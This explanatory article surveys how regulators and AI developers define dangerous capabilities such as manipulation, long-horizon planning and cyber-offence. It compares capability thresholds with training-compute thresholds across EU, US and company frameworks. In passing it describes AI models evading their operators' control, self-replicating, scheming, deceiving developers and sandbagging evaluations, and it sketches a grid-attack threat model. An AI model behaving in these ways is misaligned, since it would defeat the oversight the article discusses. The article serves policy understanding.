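# Manipulation, strategic planning and code writing as grounds for restricting AI models

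## What regulators mean by a dangerous capability

Governments and AI companies have begun to restrict some AI models because of what the models can do. A developer may have to test such a model before release, publish an account of its risks, limit who can use it, or not release it. The rules apply mainly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In this debate, an ability counts as a *dangerous capability* if it could cause severe harm when somebody misuses it or when the model acts against its operators' wishes.

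Three such abilities come up repeatedly: manipulation, strategic planning and writing code. Manipulation means changing what people believe or do by getting around their judgement. A model might hold patient, friendly conversations with hundreds of thousands of voters, each tailored to that voter's fears, and leave them with a false belief a week before an election. Strategic planning means choosing a long series of steps towards a goal and changing them when other people get in the way. Researchers worry that a model could escape its operators' control, earn money online, rent computers with it and run more copies of itself there. A model that can read a power company's software, find an unknown flaw and write a program to exploit it gives its user a way into the grid. Coding skill could also speed up AI development until stronger models are built faster than anyone can check them. The other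 main category in these rules is help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

People also use these abilities for ordinary work. Public health campaigns persuade, logistics firms plan months ahead, and most programmers who look for flaws in software want to fix them. So a regulator who wants to restrict a model for its abilities has to describe the version of the ability that does serious harm, and regulators have done this in quite different ways.

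### The working vocabulary

Much of the vocabulary goes back to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), which divides model testing into two kinds. Dangerous capability evaluations measure what a model can do, while alignment evaluations measure what it tends to do, for instance whether it resists shutdown or pursues goals nobody gave it. Researchers call such a tendency a *propensity*.

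The distinction between capability and propensity matters because a developer can change one without the other. Training a model to refuse requests for attack code makes it less likely to supply the code, but doesn't remove its ability to write it. A user may persuade the model to comply, or a thief may copy it and train the refusals away. Shevlane and colleagues therefore propose, as a rule of thumb, treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its goals are wrong.

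European regulators make the same distinction. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice from July 2025, lists fourteen capabilities and, separately, ten propensities, including a tendency to make things up. A further list covers "affordances" and other circumstances, such as the tools and computing power a model has access to, how many people use it and how closely humans monitor it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, stresses in its guide to the code that developers have to examine these other sources of risk as well as capabilities.

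How much weight each should get is a matter of judgement, and it can change which model looks worse. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, built a public scoreboard that lets the reader choose. It combines a safety score *s*, based on how a model behaves in tests, with a general capability score *c*, both out of 100:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

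The reader sets the weight *w* between 0, where only behaviour counts, and 1, where only lack of ability counts. A higher result means a safer model. In an invented example, an able, well-behaved model scores *s* = 80 for behaviour and *c* = 60 for ability, while a weak, badly behaved one scores *s* = 50 and *c* = 20. The able model's result is higher at *w* = 0, by 80 to 50, but lower at *w* = 0.5, by about 57 to 63. Someone who distrusts safeguards will set *w* high and want to restrict able models even if they behave well.

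An ability does harm only through some course of events, and a *threat model* is a step-by-step account of that course. For an attack on a power company the steps might be to find out what software the company runs, discover a flaw in it, write the exploit, move through the network without setting off alarms, and switch something off. Testers can then ask where real attackers get stuck and whether the model would get them past that point. The model need not cover every step, as Shevlane and colleagues note, since the user, hired workers or another AI system can supply what is missing. (The European drafters write "risk modelling" for the same exercise, because "threat modelling" already has its own meaning in cybersecurity.)

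*Uplift* is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with other available resources. The European definitions of weapons and cyber risk cover two forms of it. A model may enable people to carry out attacks they could not have managed before, or it may help capable attackers do more damage. California's legislators put a version of the idea into Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the state's 2025 law on frontier developers. According to AGORA's archive copy of the statute, *California SB 53* (2025), a risk does not count if it comes from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, unless the other source is a foundation model, the statute's term for a broadly trained general-purpose model. A developer can therefore point to a library or search engine that has the same information, but not to a rival's chatbot.

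A *capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do a dangerous task, or a precursor task that requires some of the same skills. The result depends heavily on how hard the testers try. A model that fails when a tester types one plain question may succeed with better instructions, software tools, twenty attempts or some extra training, so failing the simpler test doesn't show that the model lacks the capability. Researchers call this extra effort *elicitation*, and the European code's glossary describes its purpose as measuring the full range of what a model can likely attain.

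A *capability threshold* is a described level of ability at which safeguards or restrictions must begin. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a research group that tests AI models, found such thresholds in every company policy it examined, for abilities including cyberattacks, autonomous replication and automated AI research. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess these thresholds, but it does not set the level. The European code leaves developers to set and justify what it calls systemic risk tiers. Both texts describe harms, but neither specifies the point at which a skill such as hacking becomes too great.

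Lawmakers also have to decide which models the rules cover, and they mostly do so by size, which can mean either parameters or training compute. A model's *parameters*, also called weights, are the numbers inside it that training adjusts; anyone who copies them has the model. *Training compute* is the amount of arithmetic used to adjust them, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations on numbers. A model with fairly few parameters can still have high training compute if its developer trains it on an enormous amount of text. SB 53 and the EU's AI Act both measure size by compute, with thresholds of 10^26 and 10^25 operations respectively.

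### Nine capabilities from 2023

Shevlane and colleagues were twenty-one authors, several of them from the companies that build frontier models (Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic) and the rest from universities and policy institutes. They confined themselves to extreme risks, which they put at roughly tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or political and social disruption on the scale of a war between states. With that in mind they listed nine capabilities, without claiming that the list was complete:

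- Cyber-offence: finding flaws in systems, writing code that exploits them, and working inside a network without detection. A coding assistant could also plant subtle bugs for later use.
- Deception: telling believable lies, predicting their effect, and remembering what to hold back.
- Persuasion and manipulation: shifting people's beliefs, even towards false ones, and getting them to do things they otherwise would not.
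- Political strategy: the planning and the reading of other people that an actor needs to win and use political influence.
- Weapons acquisition: getting hold of weapons, or helping to build new ones.
- Long-horizon planning: making plans with many dependent steps, in many fields, and adapting them to obstacles and opponents.
- AI development: building new AI systems, or making people who build risky ones much more productive.
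- Situational awareness: telling whether it is in training, under test or in real use, and acting differently in each case.
- Self-proliferation: breaking out of its environment, earning money, buying computing power and running other AI systems.

Several of these entries cover manipulation, since deception and political strategy both involve influencing people. Writing code has no entry of its own, but it is part of cyber-offence, and AI development would be hard without it. The entry on planning is stricter than the everyday word suggests, because the skill has to carry over to unfamiliar settings and not rely mainly on trial and error. A model that books a long trip by trying things until they work would not qualify.

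Planning is a slightly odd item on the list. Shevlane and colleagues say they left out many generally useful abilities, such as browsing the internet and understanding text, even though these matter for the harms in question. Planning looks at least as general as browsing, and nobody would call a model dangerous if all it could do was plan well. Presumably they kept it because a model without it could not carry out the worst scenarios, most of which, in their view, combine several dangerous capabilities.

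Later compilers kept much of the list, though not always the item on planning. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that merges 74 earlier frameworks, has an entry called "dangerous capabilities". The version reproduced in *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) includes the other eight items but omits long-horizon planning. The same group surveyed 272 experts, and dangerous capabilities were among the five risks they expected to do the most severe harm between 2025 and 2030. Only four of the world's hundred largest companies acknowledged this risk in their public documents.

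### The official definitions

The first US attempt at a definition came in October 2023 with President Biden's Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained, widely applicable model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Such a model might, for example, make it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyber operations by automatically finding and exploiting flaws, or allow "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation.

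The definition's examples included deception only as a way for a model to evade the people in charge of it, not as something it might do to the public at their request. The definition was based on capability rather than propensity. A model fell under it if someone could easily modify the model to show the ability, even if the developer shipped it with safeguards meant to block the dangerous uses. The definition no longer has legal force because President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

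The European code is the broadest of the official texts. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to meet the AI Act's binding duties for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Signatories must always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The European Commission's text describes harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The description covers only models that enable persuasion, deception or personalised targeting aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions, such as central bankers. It therefore excludes a model that cheats a single pensioner out of her savings.

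An appendix to the code then lists the fourteen capabilities as possible sources of these risks. They include the capability "to manipulate, persuade, or deceive", "long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising", offensive cyber capabilities, and the ability to automate AI research and development. Of the nine capabilities on the 2023 list, only political strategy has no obvious counterpart here, and "strategising" may be meant to cover it. Although the code lists planning as a possible source of risk, none of the four risks is about planning as such. The description of loss of control does not use the word, but it includes deception, self-replication, power-seeking and the autonomous creation or improvement of AI models, all of which would take planning to do well.

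California's legislators started from the damage. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a developer's frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- acted, without meaningful human oversight, in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
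- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition comes closest to covering manipulation in its clause on crimes, which counts "theft by false pretense" as theft. A model that swindled people on its own initiative could meet the definition if the losses from one incident passed a billion dollars. A campaign that misled half an electorate would not, because it need not kill anyone or destroy any property. The statute does treat one kind of deception as a critical safety incident in its own right. Developers must report it when a model deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

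The wording on cyberattacks is also narrower than it looks. The clause about helping someone covers only CBRN weapons, and the cyberattack clause applies only if no human was meaningfully in charge. Read literally, neither clause covers a criminal who uses a model as a skilled assistant and directs each step. The 2023 order and the European code both cover models that *enable* cyberattacks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill with otherwise very similar wording, adds help with a "cyber weapon" to the first clause.

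| | Manipulating people | Strategic planning | Writing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues, 2023 | Persuasion and manipulation; deception; political strategy | Long-horizon planning | Cyber-offence; AI development |
| US order of 2023 in the Federal Register, since rescinded | Only deception that helps a model evade control | Not named; nearest is evading control | Offensive cyber operations |
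| EU code of practice from the European Commission, 2025 | One of the four risks, and a listed capability | A listed capability; nearest risk is loss of control | Cyber offence as a risk; automating AI research as a capability |
| SB 53 in the AGORA copy, 2025 | Theft by false pretense; deceiving the developer as a reportable incident | Not named; nearest is evading control | Cyberattack without meaningful human oversight |

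### Where the three abilities end up

The gap over manipulation extends beyond California. CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared nine frameworks up to June 2026 in *Toward a Federal Framework*. It found that every US state bill it examined covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes committed with little human control, and that most add loss of control. Large-scale manipulation appears on the European side. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so the American pattern is settled for now. The way the bills measure harm must be part of the explanation, since damage to an election or to public debate is hard to measure in deaths or dollars. CSIS found that all the bills set high thresholds in those terms, whereas the European approach also covers violations of rights.

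Regulators usually treat planning as part of a broader category, either "autonomy" or "loss of control". The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, has a set of "autonomy tasks" that cover simplified AI research, simplified self-replication and the skills that lead up to dangerous abilities. In the United States, the closest wording is in a bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill's list of dangers includes loss of control and "scheming behavior", a phrase AI researchers use for a model that hides its real aims while it works towards them. Scheming requires planning, but the term only covers models that have bad motives of their own. A regulator worried about an obedient model that is very good at strategy and works for a user with bad intentions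 would find little in the American texts that applies.

No official list names code writing itself, but it has the firmest place of the three capabilities because every list includes cyberattack. Automated AI research, the other use of code writing that concerns regulators, is much less established. The European appendix and many companies' own policies include it, but the definitions in the 2023 order and SB 53 do not mention it.

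Federal policy has since narrowed to hacking. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 created a category called the "covered frontier model" and left officials to decide which models belong in it, using a classified set of tests. According to the Congressional Research Service, the tests concern cyber capabilities, and developers take part voluntarily, giving the government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners receive it. Manipulation and planning play no part in deciding which models are covered. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finalised the arrangement at the start of August. It had still not published the framework in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), so outsiders could not tell which models it applied to.

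## The case for restricting models by what they can do

Supporters of capability-based rules argue that the harm a model can cause depends on what it can do. For example, a model must be able to find flaws in software before anyone can use it to break into a power company, however much its developer spent on computing power. A model with that ability is dangerous in the wrong hands even if a small team trained it cheaply. Supporters therefore want regulators to look at a model's abilities, and to treat its size, price and maker as clues at best.

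In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed to a US Senate subcommittee that the most powerful models should need a government licence. He said the easiest rule would be a threshold based on training compute. He preferred thresholds based on ability, which would be harder to define but more accurate, and gave as examples a model that can manipulate people's beliefs or behaviour and one that could help to create new biological agents. Manipulation was therefore discussed in Washington early on, so its absence from the later American bills is a little odd.

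### Why start from ability

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out the argument in detail. Its twenty-four authors came from AI companies, universities and think tanks, and did not necessarily endorse every claim. They argued mainly against relying on rules for particular sectors, such as policing or power supply. Those rules bind hospitals, banks and police forces, which regulators can find and inspect, but do little about a criminal gang or a hostile government that uses the same model. The developer of a general-purpose model can't know in advance which customers will misuse it, so the rules have to apply to the model before customers get it.

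Anderljung and colleagues add that the developer's own precautions are unreliable. Models can have abilities that nobody planned or noticed, users keep finding ways around refusals, and models spread. At the time, a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars to train but very little to run, so far more people could misuse one than could build one. Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and copies were on several websites within a week. This is good evidence that models spread once people have the weights. A Stanford team then retrained LLaMA on another model's answers for less than $600, in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT. Later research found that this method did not match the larger model's abilities, so the Stanford case is much weaker evidence that anyone can copy an ability for a few hundred dollars.

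Training methods that reach an ability with less computing power still raise a question of fairness between developers. Suppose two models are equally good at hacking, but one took a hundred times as much computing power to train. A rule based on compute may restrict that model and ignore the other, though both would be equally useful to a criminal. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a briefing from an industry body that leading developers set up, says that in practice a compute threshold can miss small models with harmful abilities and overload evaluators with large models that have only harmless ones.

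However, Anderljung and colleagues' rules cover only broadly trained models and leave out narrow ones, even dangerous ones. They mention a drug-discovery system that produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons, when researchers set it to look for the most toxic molecules it could find. They reason that anyone who builds such a system to find poisons knows what it is for, so it is easier to hold that person liable and more targeted laws can deal with it. That seems sensible, but it limits the principle of "equal abilities, equal rules" to general-purpose models.

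Knowing what a model can do also helps a regulator choose safeguards. A finding that the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, for example, is a fairly direct reason to screen orders for synthetic DNA. A training-compute figure doesn't help a regulator choose between that, watching for customers who are writing exploits, and protecting the model's weights from theft.

The Frontier Model Forum accepts that regulating risk itself would be ideal in principle. Aviation regulators can set a maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have plenty of data and understand how aircraft fail. Nobody has comparable data for frontier AI. The forum therefore calls capability thresholds an "effective compromise", since they are closer to the harm than compute is and easier to measure than risk. It also describes an approach, which it credits to Meta, of listing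 intolerable outcomes and then assessing whether the model would uniquely enable somebody to bring one about. This is close to assessing uplift. The forum has an interest in preferring capability thresholds because it represents companies that write their own, but its reasoning holds up regardless.

The weakness of restricting models by what they can do is that, as Anderljung and colleagues concede, whether an action does harm may "depend almost entirely on context" that the developer cannot see. A company and a propagandist may type the same request for persuasive copy. This is a bigger problem for manipulation than for hacking, because a working exploit for a power station's control software is alarming in almost anyone's hands, though the station's own security staff would want one too.

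### From a threat model to a decision

Developers have turned the argument into a procedure, which they publish as a *safety framework*. The power-company attack from the previous section shows how the parts connect. The details here are invented:

1. **Threat model.** Most attackers get stuck at the exploit, because very few people can write a working one for the software that controls the switches.
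2. **Threshold.** The developer sets the line at a model that can write such an exploit for someone with no specialist training.
3. **Early-warning test.** Realistic trials are slow and expensive, so testers begin with something easier that any model near the threshold should manage, such as exploiting known flaws in practice software. If the model passes, they run the full trial.
4. **Safeguard.** If the model has crossed the threshold, or the testers cannot rule it out, the developer adds protections that fit the threat model. It might block requests for exploits, check who its customers are and lock down the weights.
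5. **Decision.** Senior staff judge whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model, release it to a few users, or hold it back.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) follows nearly the same order. Microsoft monitors models for "leading indicators" of high-risk capabilities, assesses them more deeply, applies security and safety measures, and then decides whether to deploy them. The thresholds cover CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy, with no separate entry for manipulation. In the 2026 edition, Microsoft tracks capabilities that it thinks could emerge in the short to medium term and threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. The company policies that METR compared all include thresholds, security for model weights, measures against misuse after release, and conditions for halting a release.

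The early-warning test is useful only if models pass it well before they cross the threshold. If a developer tests every three months, the gap between passing the test and crossing the threshold has to be greater than the progress a model can make in three months, plus what users will add later with better tools and instructions. If the gap is too small, the developer will find out too late that a model has crossed the threshold, but making it too large means running expensive trials on models that pose no danger.

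Matching the safeguard to the threat model is harder for some abilities than for others. For hacking, a developer can greatly reduce the risk by controlling what outside customers get. But the most likely heavy user of automated AI research is the developer itself. Identity checks on customers don't restrict a company that runs thousands of copies of its own model to design the next one, so the safeguard has to limit what the company does internally, which the company has an obvious reason not to want.

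Restricting models by capability depends heavily on how the threshold is worded, and some thresholds are much more precise than others. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" level for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It can do so by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. Evaluators can build tests from this definition, but they could easily disagree about which targets count as reasonably hardened, or how much of a bottleneck the model must remove, even if they are all competent.

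OpenAI's top threshold for AI self-improvement, in the same document, includes a number. A model crosses it if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. Anyone with the company's records could check that, but only after several months of extremely fast progress, when the safeguard would be late. OpenAI evidently saw this, because it paired the number with an earlier sign, a superhuman research-scientist agent. That sign might come in time, but it is about as vague as the cyber threshold. It may be hard for a threshold to be both precise and early here, because progress is easy to measure once it has happened, but an ability that will cause the progress has to be described in words.

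The other two leading developers measured AI research ability against their own employees. Anthropic's 2025 policy set one threshold at a model that can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Google DeepMind set one at a model that can do the work of any team at Google that is trying to improve AI, for about the same cost. Both are vivid and a manager at either company would have a fair idea what they mean. Outsiders would have more trouble, and the yardstick moves whenever the company changes what it asks junior researchers to do. (The companies also disagree about whether persuasion belongs in these documents at all.)

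Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed Chinese research institute, has tied its thresholds to consequences more visibly. For each risk, its 2025 framework sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line at the level it considers intolerable. Below the yellow line, in the green zone, developers can deploy models normally and keep monitoring them. In the yellow zone they must strengthen safeguards and control who gets access, and in the red zone they must suspend development, deployment or both.

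When the laboratory tested leading models against these lines in mid-2025, none was in a red zone, and none had reached the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models were in the yellow zone for self-replication and strategic deception. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation because they influenced people effectively. This ability, which most American bills leave out, triggered the laboratory's warning most often. A yellow result for persuasion shows that a model changed people's minds in a test, but not that it could swing an election. Models have improved a great deal since the tests, so the green results for hacking are weak evidence about today's models.

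The effort to restrict models by what they can do began with a voluntary pledge. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model" if they could not keep its risks below them, according to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*. Each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them. Much of the current legislative effort aims to move at least one of those decisions to somebody else.

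### Abilities that no company may build

The ordinary procedure assumes that a good enough safeguard exists. A growing number of people in the industry and in Congress doubt that one exists for the worst cases. Their reasoning can start from two premises that Anderljung and colleagues used in 2023, that users get around safeguards and that thieves copy models. If both are true, the only dependable protection against a sufficiently harmful ability is for nobody to build a model that has it.

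Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in December 2026 that it is "imperative that governments and countries put dangerous AI capabilities off limits", as Giella (2026) reported in *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves*. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) is more careful. A chapter heading calls for legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities, but the summary asks only for "an important, evidence-based conversation" about whether to put them off-limits, and the document does not give a complete list of these capabilities.

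Microsoft is more definite about automated AI research. It wants governments to set "graduated boundaries" that would leave people free to do research with AI's help, but would tighten as systems became more capable and autonomous. The aim is to prevent a chain of AI systems from building ever stronger successors without meaningful human oversight. For other abilities, Microsoft wants legislators to create regulatory powers in advance. A regulator would start by demanding information, tests and safeguards, and could go as far as restricting access to computing power or allowing "stronger public control". Microsoft sells computing power to other AI developers, so it would help enforce some of these rules as well as obey them.

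The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would go beyond fixed limits on what models can do. It would let CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing frontier models (quoted in Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues conclude that in effect it could ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use and before release. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

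Jacobs justified the bill by pointing out that companies currently write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). She described the power to stop a model as an emergency power for "serious and immediate danger". That power would take effect almost immediately, while most of the bill's other provisions would take effect after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem because AI is advancing so quickly.

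Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, in a news release that Targeted News Service distributed, as oversight for the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. The Act would work like a licence, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing, whereas the SAFE AI Act relies on the government's own evaluators. Under an emergency power, the government must show that a model is dangerous, while under a licence the developer must show that it is safe enough. If tests often miss abilities, a falsely reassuring result does damage under either system, but an inconclusive result under a licence keeps the model off the market.

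Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agrees with Smith on mandatory testing and on limits to self-improving AI, but wants more. Giella reports that Amodei proposed evaluators with "employee-like access" inside companies, a mandatory wait before certain deployments, and a slower pace of development overall. In a November 2026 essay, Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He argues partly that competence takes time to learn, as it did for commercial airlines, which now make millions of flights without accidents.

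A month earlier, Anthropic had asked Congress for something much narrower. Its draft bill, which Politico obtained, would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's SB 53 defines as catastrophic. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. A model with an alarming ability that posed no imminent risk would presumably stay on sale. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them if the fee did not depend on the result.

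In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for a different kind of limit, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. In a short commentary with the same title, the education writer Stephen Downes (2026) called this a fancy way of "saying there are no limits" and noted that OpenAI offers perplexity as a standard for measuring progress. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. It tracks general ability, and a regulator could not use it to tell whether a model could hack a power company. Downes is too dismissive of the safeguards proposal, which is the same idea as a safety framework, but "evolving" limits do leave open who may change them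 and when.

Growth in a model's abilities is hard to cap because it is hard to measure. A regulator can test whether a model writes working exploits, but "20% more capable than last year" has no agreed meaning. That is probably why the SAFE AI Act's drafters added inputs as an alternative, and why Amodei's proposal is based on a number of days. California's SB 27, a bill from December 2026, uses inputs and time from the start. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it would cap the share of computing power that the biggest developers can use for frontier research, and make them wait before using a new model to automate that research. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors. Both rules are meant to slow the growth of abilities, but inspectors could enforce them without measuring any ability.

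### Abilities that appear only after training

An obvious objection to capability rules is that nobody knows what a model can do until its developer has trained it. Anderljung and colleagues largely accept this. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly with more computing power and data, but particular skills can appear suddenly. They cite modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, while acknowledging a dispute about whether the jumps are real or result from how researchers score the tests. Users also keep finding new ways to draw out a model's abilities after release, such as telling it to reason step by step.

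The objection is weaker than it seems for misuse by customers, because they can't use a model before its release, so a test between training and release comes in time. Such a test comes too late for other threats. Before release, a thief can steal the weights, a company can use the model in its own research, and the model can escape its test environment. These threats are the reason to test models before internal use, as the SAFE AI Act would require, and to run early-warning tests on partly trained versions. Neither measure covers a skill that appears between two tests.

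To deal with the remaining gap, Anderljung and colleagues advise regulators to assume that any model more advanced than the current best might be a frontier model, which they define as one that *could* have dangerous capabilities. The developer would assess the risks both before and after training. In 2023, well before anyone in Congress had drafted such a clause, they also suggested a possible stricter standard, under which developers would avoid large jumps in ability between generations. Smaller steps make the early-warning margin easier to maintain, but they slow progress and require more rounds of testing.

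A regulator who follows this advice needs a way to choose which models to test. Anderljung and colleagues propose very large training runs as an initial filter, and mention 10^26 operations, which probably no model had reached at the time. The Frontier Model Forum likewise considers compute "at best" a first filter. So most people who want to restrict models by ability still use compute to decide which models to test. Unlike supporters of compute thresholds, they want the test result, not the size of the training run, to determine the restrictions.

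No filter or test before release can account for everything users will later add to a model. The 2023 proposal is to repeat the assessment when significant new information emerges and update the safeguards to match. A company that runs the model on its own servers can do that quickly, but a developer that has published the weights can't change the safeguards on copies other people hold. Anderljung and colleagues call open release an important public good but would hold back potentially dangerous models until developers can show that releasing them openly is safe, much as security researchers keep a new flaw secret until the affected company has had time to fix it.

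## The case for training compute as the first test

Supporters of compute thresholds argue that a large training run is the best available reason to look more closely at a model, not that it makes the model dangerous.

The most detailed case is in *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article from the Institute for Law and AI, reaches much the same view and calls the threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

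### Counting the operations

The usual estimate for a language model is

C = 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 6 comes from the work a computer does for each parameter whenever it processes a token. To predict the next token, it multiplies the parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

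Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text requires an estimated 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is under the EU's threshold of 10^25. With 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the estimate is about 3.8 × 10^25, nearly four times the EU's threshold but well under the American states' 10^26. Meta released Llama models of about these sizes in 2024. A developer who kept to 15 trillion tokens would cross the EU's threshold at about 111 billion parameters.

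Some models, called mixtures of experts, use only part of their parameters for each token. For these models, N in the formula should count only the parameters in use. The formula leaves out any training after the main run.

A regulator can check the reported training compute against the hardware. By Heim and Koessler's figures, one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, one chip would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 operations, and a thousand chips would need about a year. Real chips don't run at full speed all the time, so the training would take longer.

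### Why compute comes before ability

Runs of this size are so expensive that developers plan them carefully and know roughly how many operations each will take before it starts. Developers can't test a model's capabilities until it is at least partly trained, but a developer who expects to cross a compute threshold can secure its computers before there are any weights to steal.

Outsiders can also check a developer's training compute figure. The company that rents out the chips can count the operations without seeing the training data or the model's design. Checking a developer's claims about a model's abilities takes much more access, and an inspector may have to rerun the tests.

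Heim and Koessler also think a compute threshold is harder to cheat than a capability threshold. To stay under a compute threshold, a developer has to train the model less, which generally makes it worse. A developer could stay under a capability threshold by choosing tests the model does badly on, or by getting the model to underperform deliberately, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

Developers can still get around a compute threshold. A developer could train a large model, use it to train a small one (a method called *distillation*) and report only the operations used to train the small one. The European Commission's guidelines partly prevent this by also counting the original model's compute when deciding whether the small one is a general-purpose model, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).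 *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) examines several legal loopholes and accepts that the measure is imperfect. It explains that lawmakers use compute anyway because it makes potentially dangerous systems easy to identify in advance.

Compute also reflects what a developer can afford. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024, and one of 10^26 about $70 million. They assumed a rental price of $1.80 an hour for each chip, which they call rather optimistic, and left out staff and earlier experiments. Even at these low estimates, very few university laboratories could pay for such a run, so the threshold spares them the cost of complying. This advantage shrinks over time. The number of operations that a dollar buys on AI chips has doubled about every 2.1 years, and if that continues, a run of 10^26 operations will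 cost $7 million by about 2031.

The link between compute and danger is the most disputed part of the case. More training compute reliably lowers a model's *loss*, the error it makes in predicting text. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk. None of these links is exact, so Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk." Whether compute predicts dangerous abilities in particular has to be tested empirically.

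The Institute for Law and AI's article uses the loose link between training compute and capability to argue for a compute test. Early, smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and performance then jumped once training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations. If nobody can predict what a larger model will be able to do, it makes sense to start by examining models larger than any before them. This seems right, though it supports a threshold near the largest existing training runs and gives little support to one far below them.

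### What the number should decide

The cruder the measure, the lighter and more reversible its consequences should be. Heim and Koessler would therefore use training compute to determine which developers must notify the regulator, test a model and assess its risks. The test results would then determine which safeguards are necessary. Compute would also trigger a few precautions that can't wait for the results, such as protecting the weights, but a developer could drop these if the tests showed that the model didn't need them.

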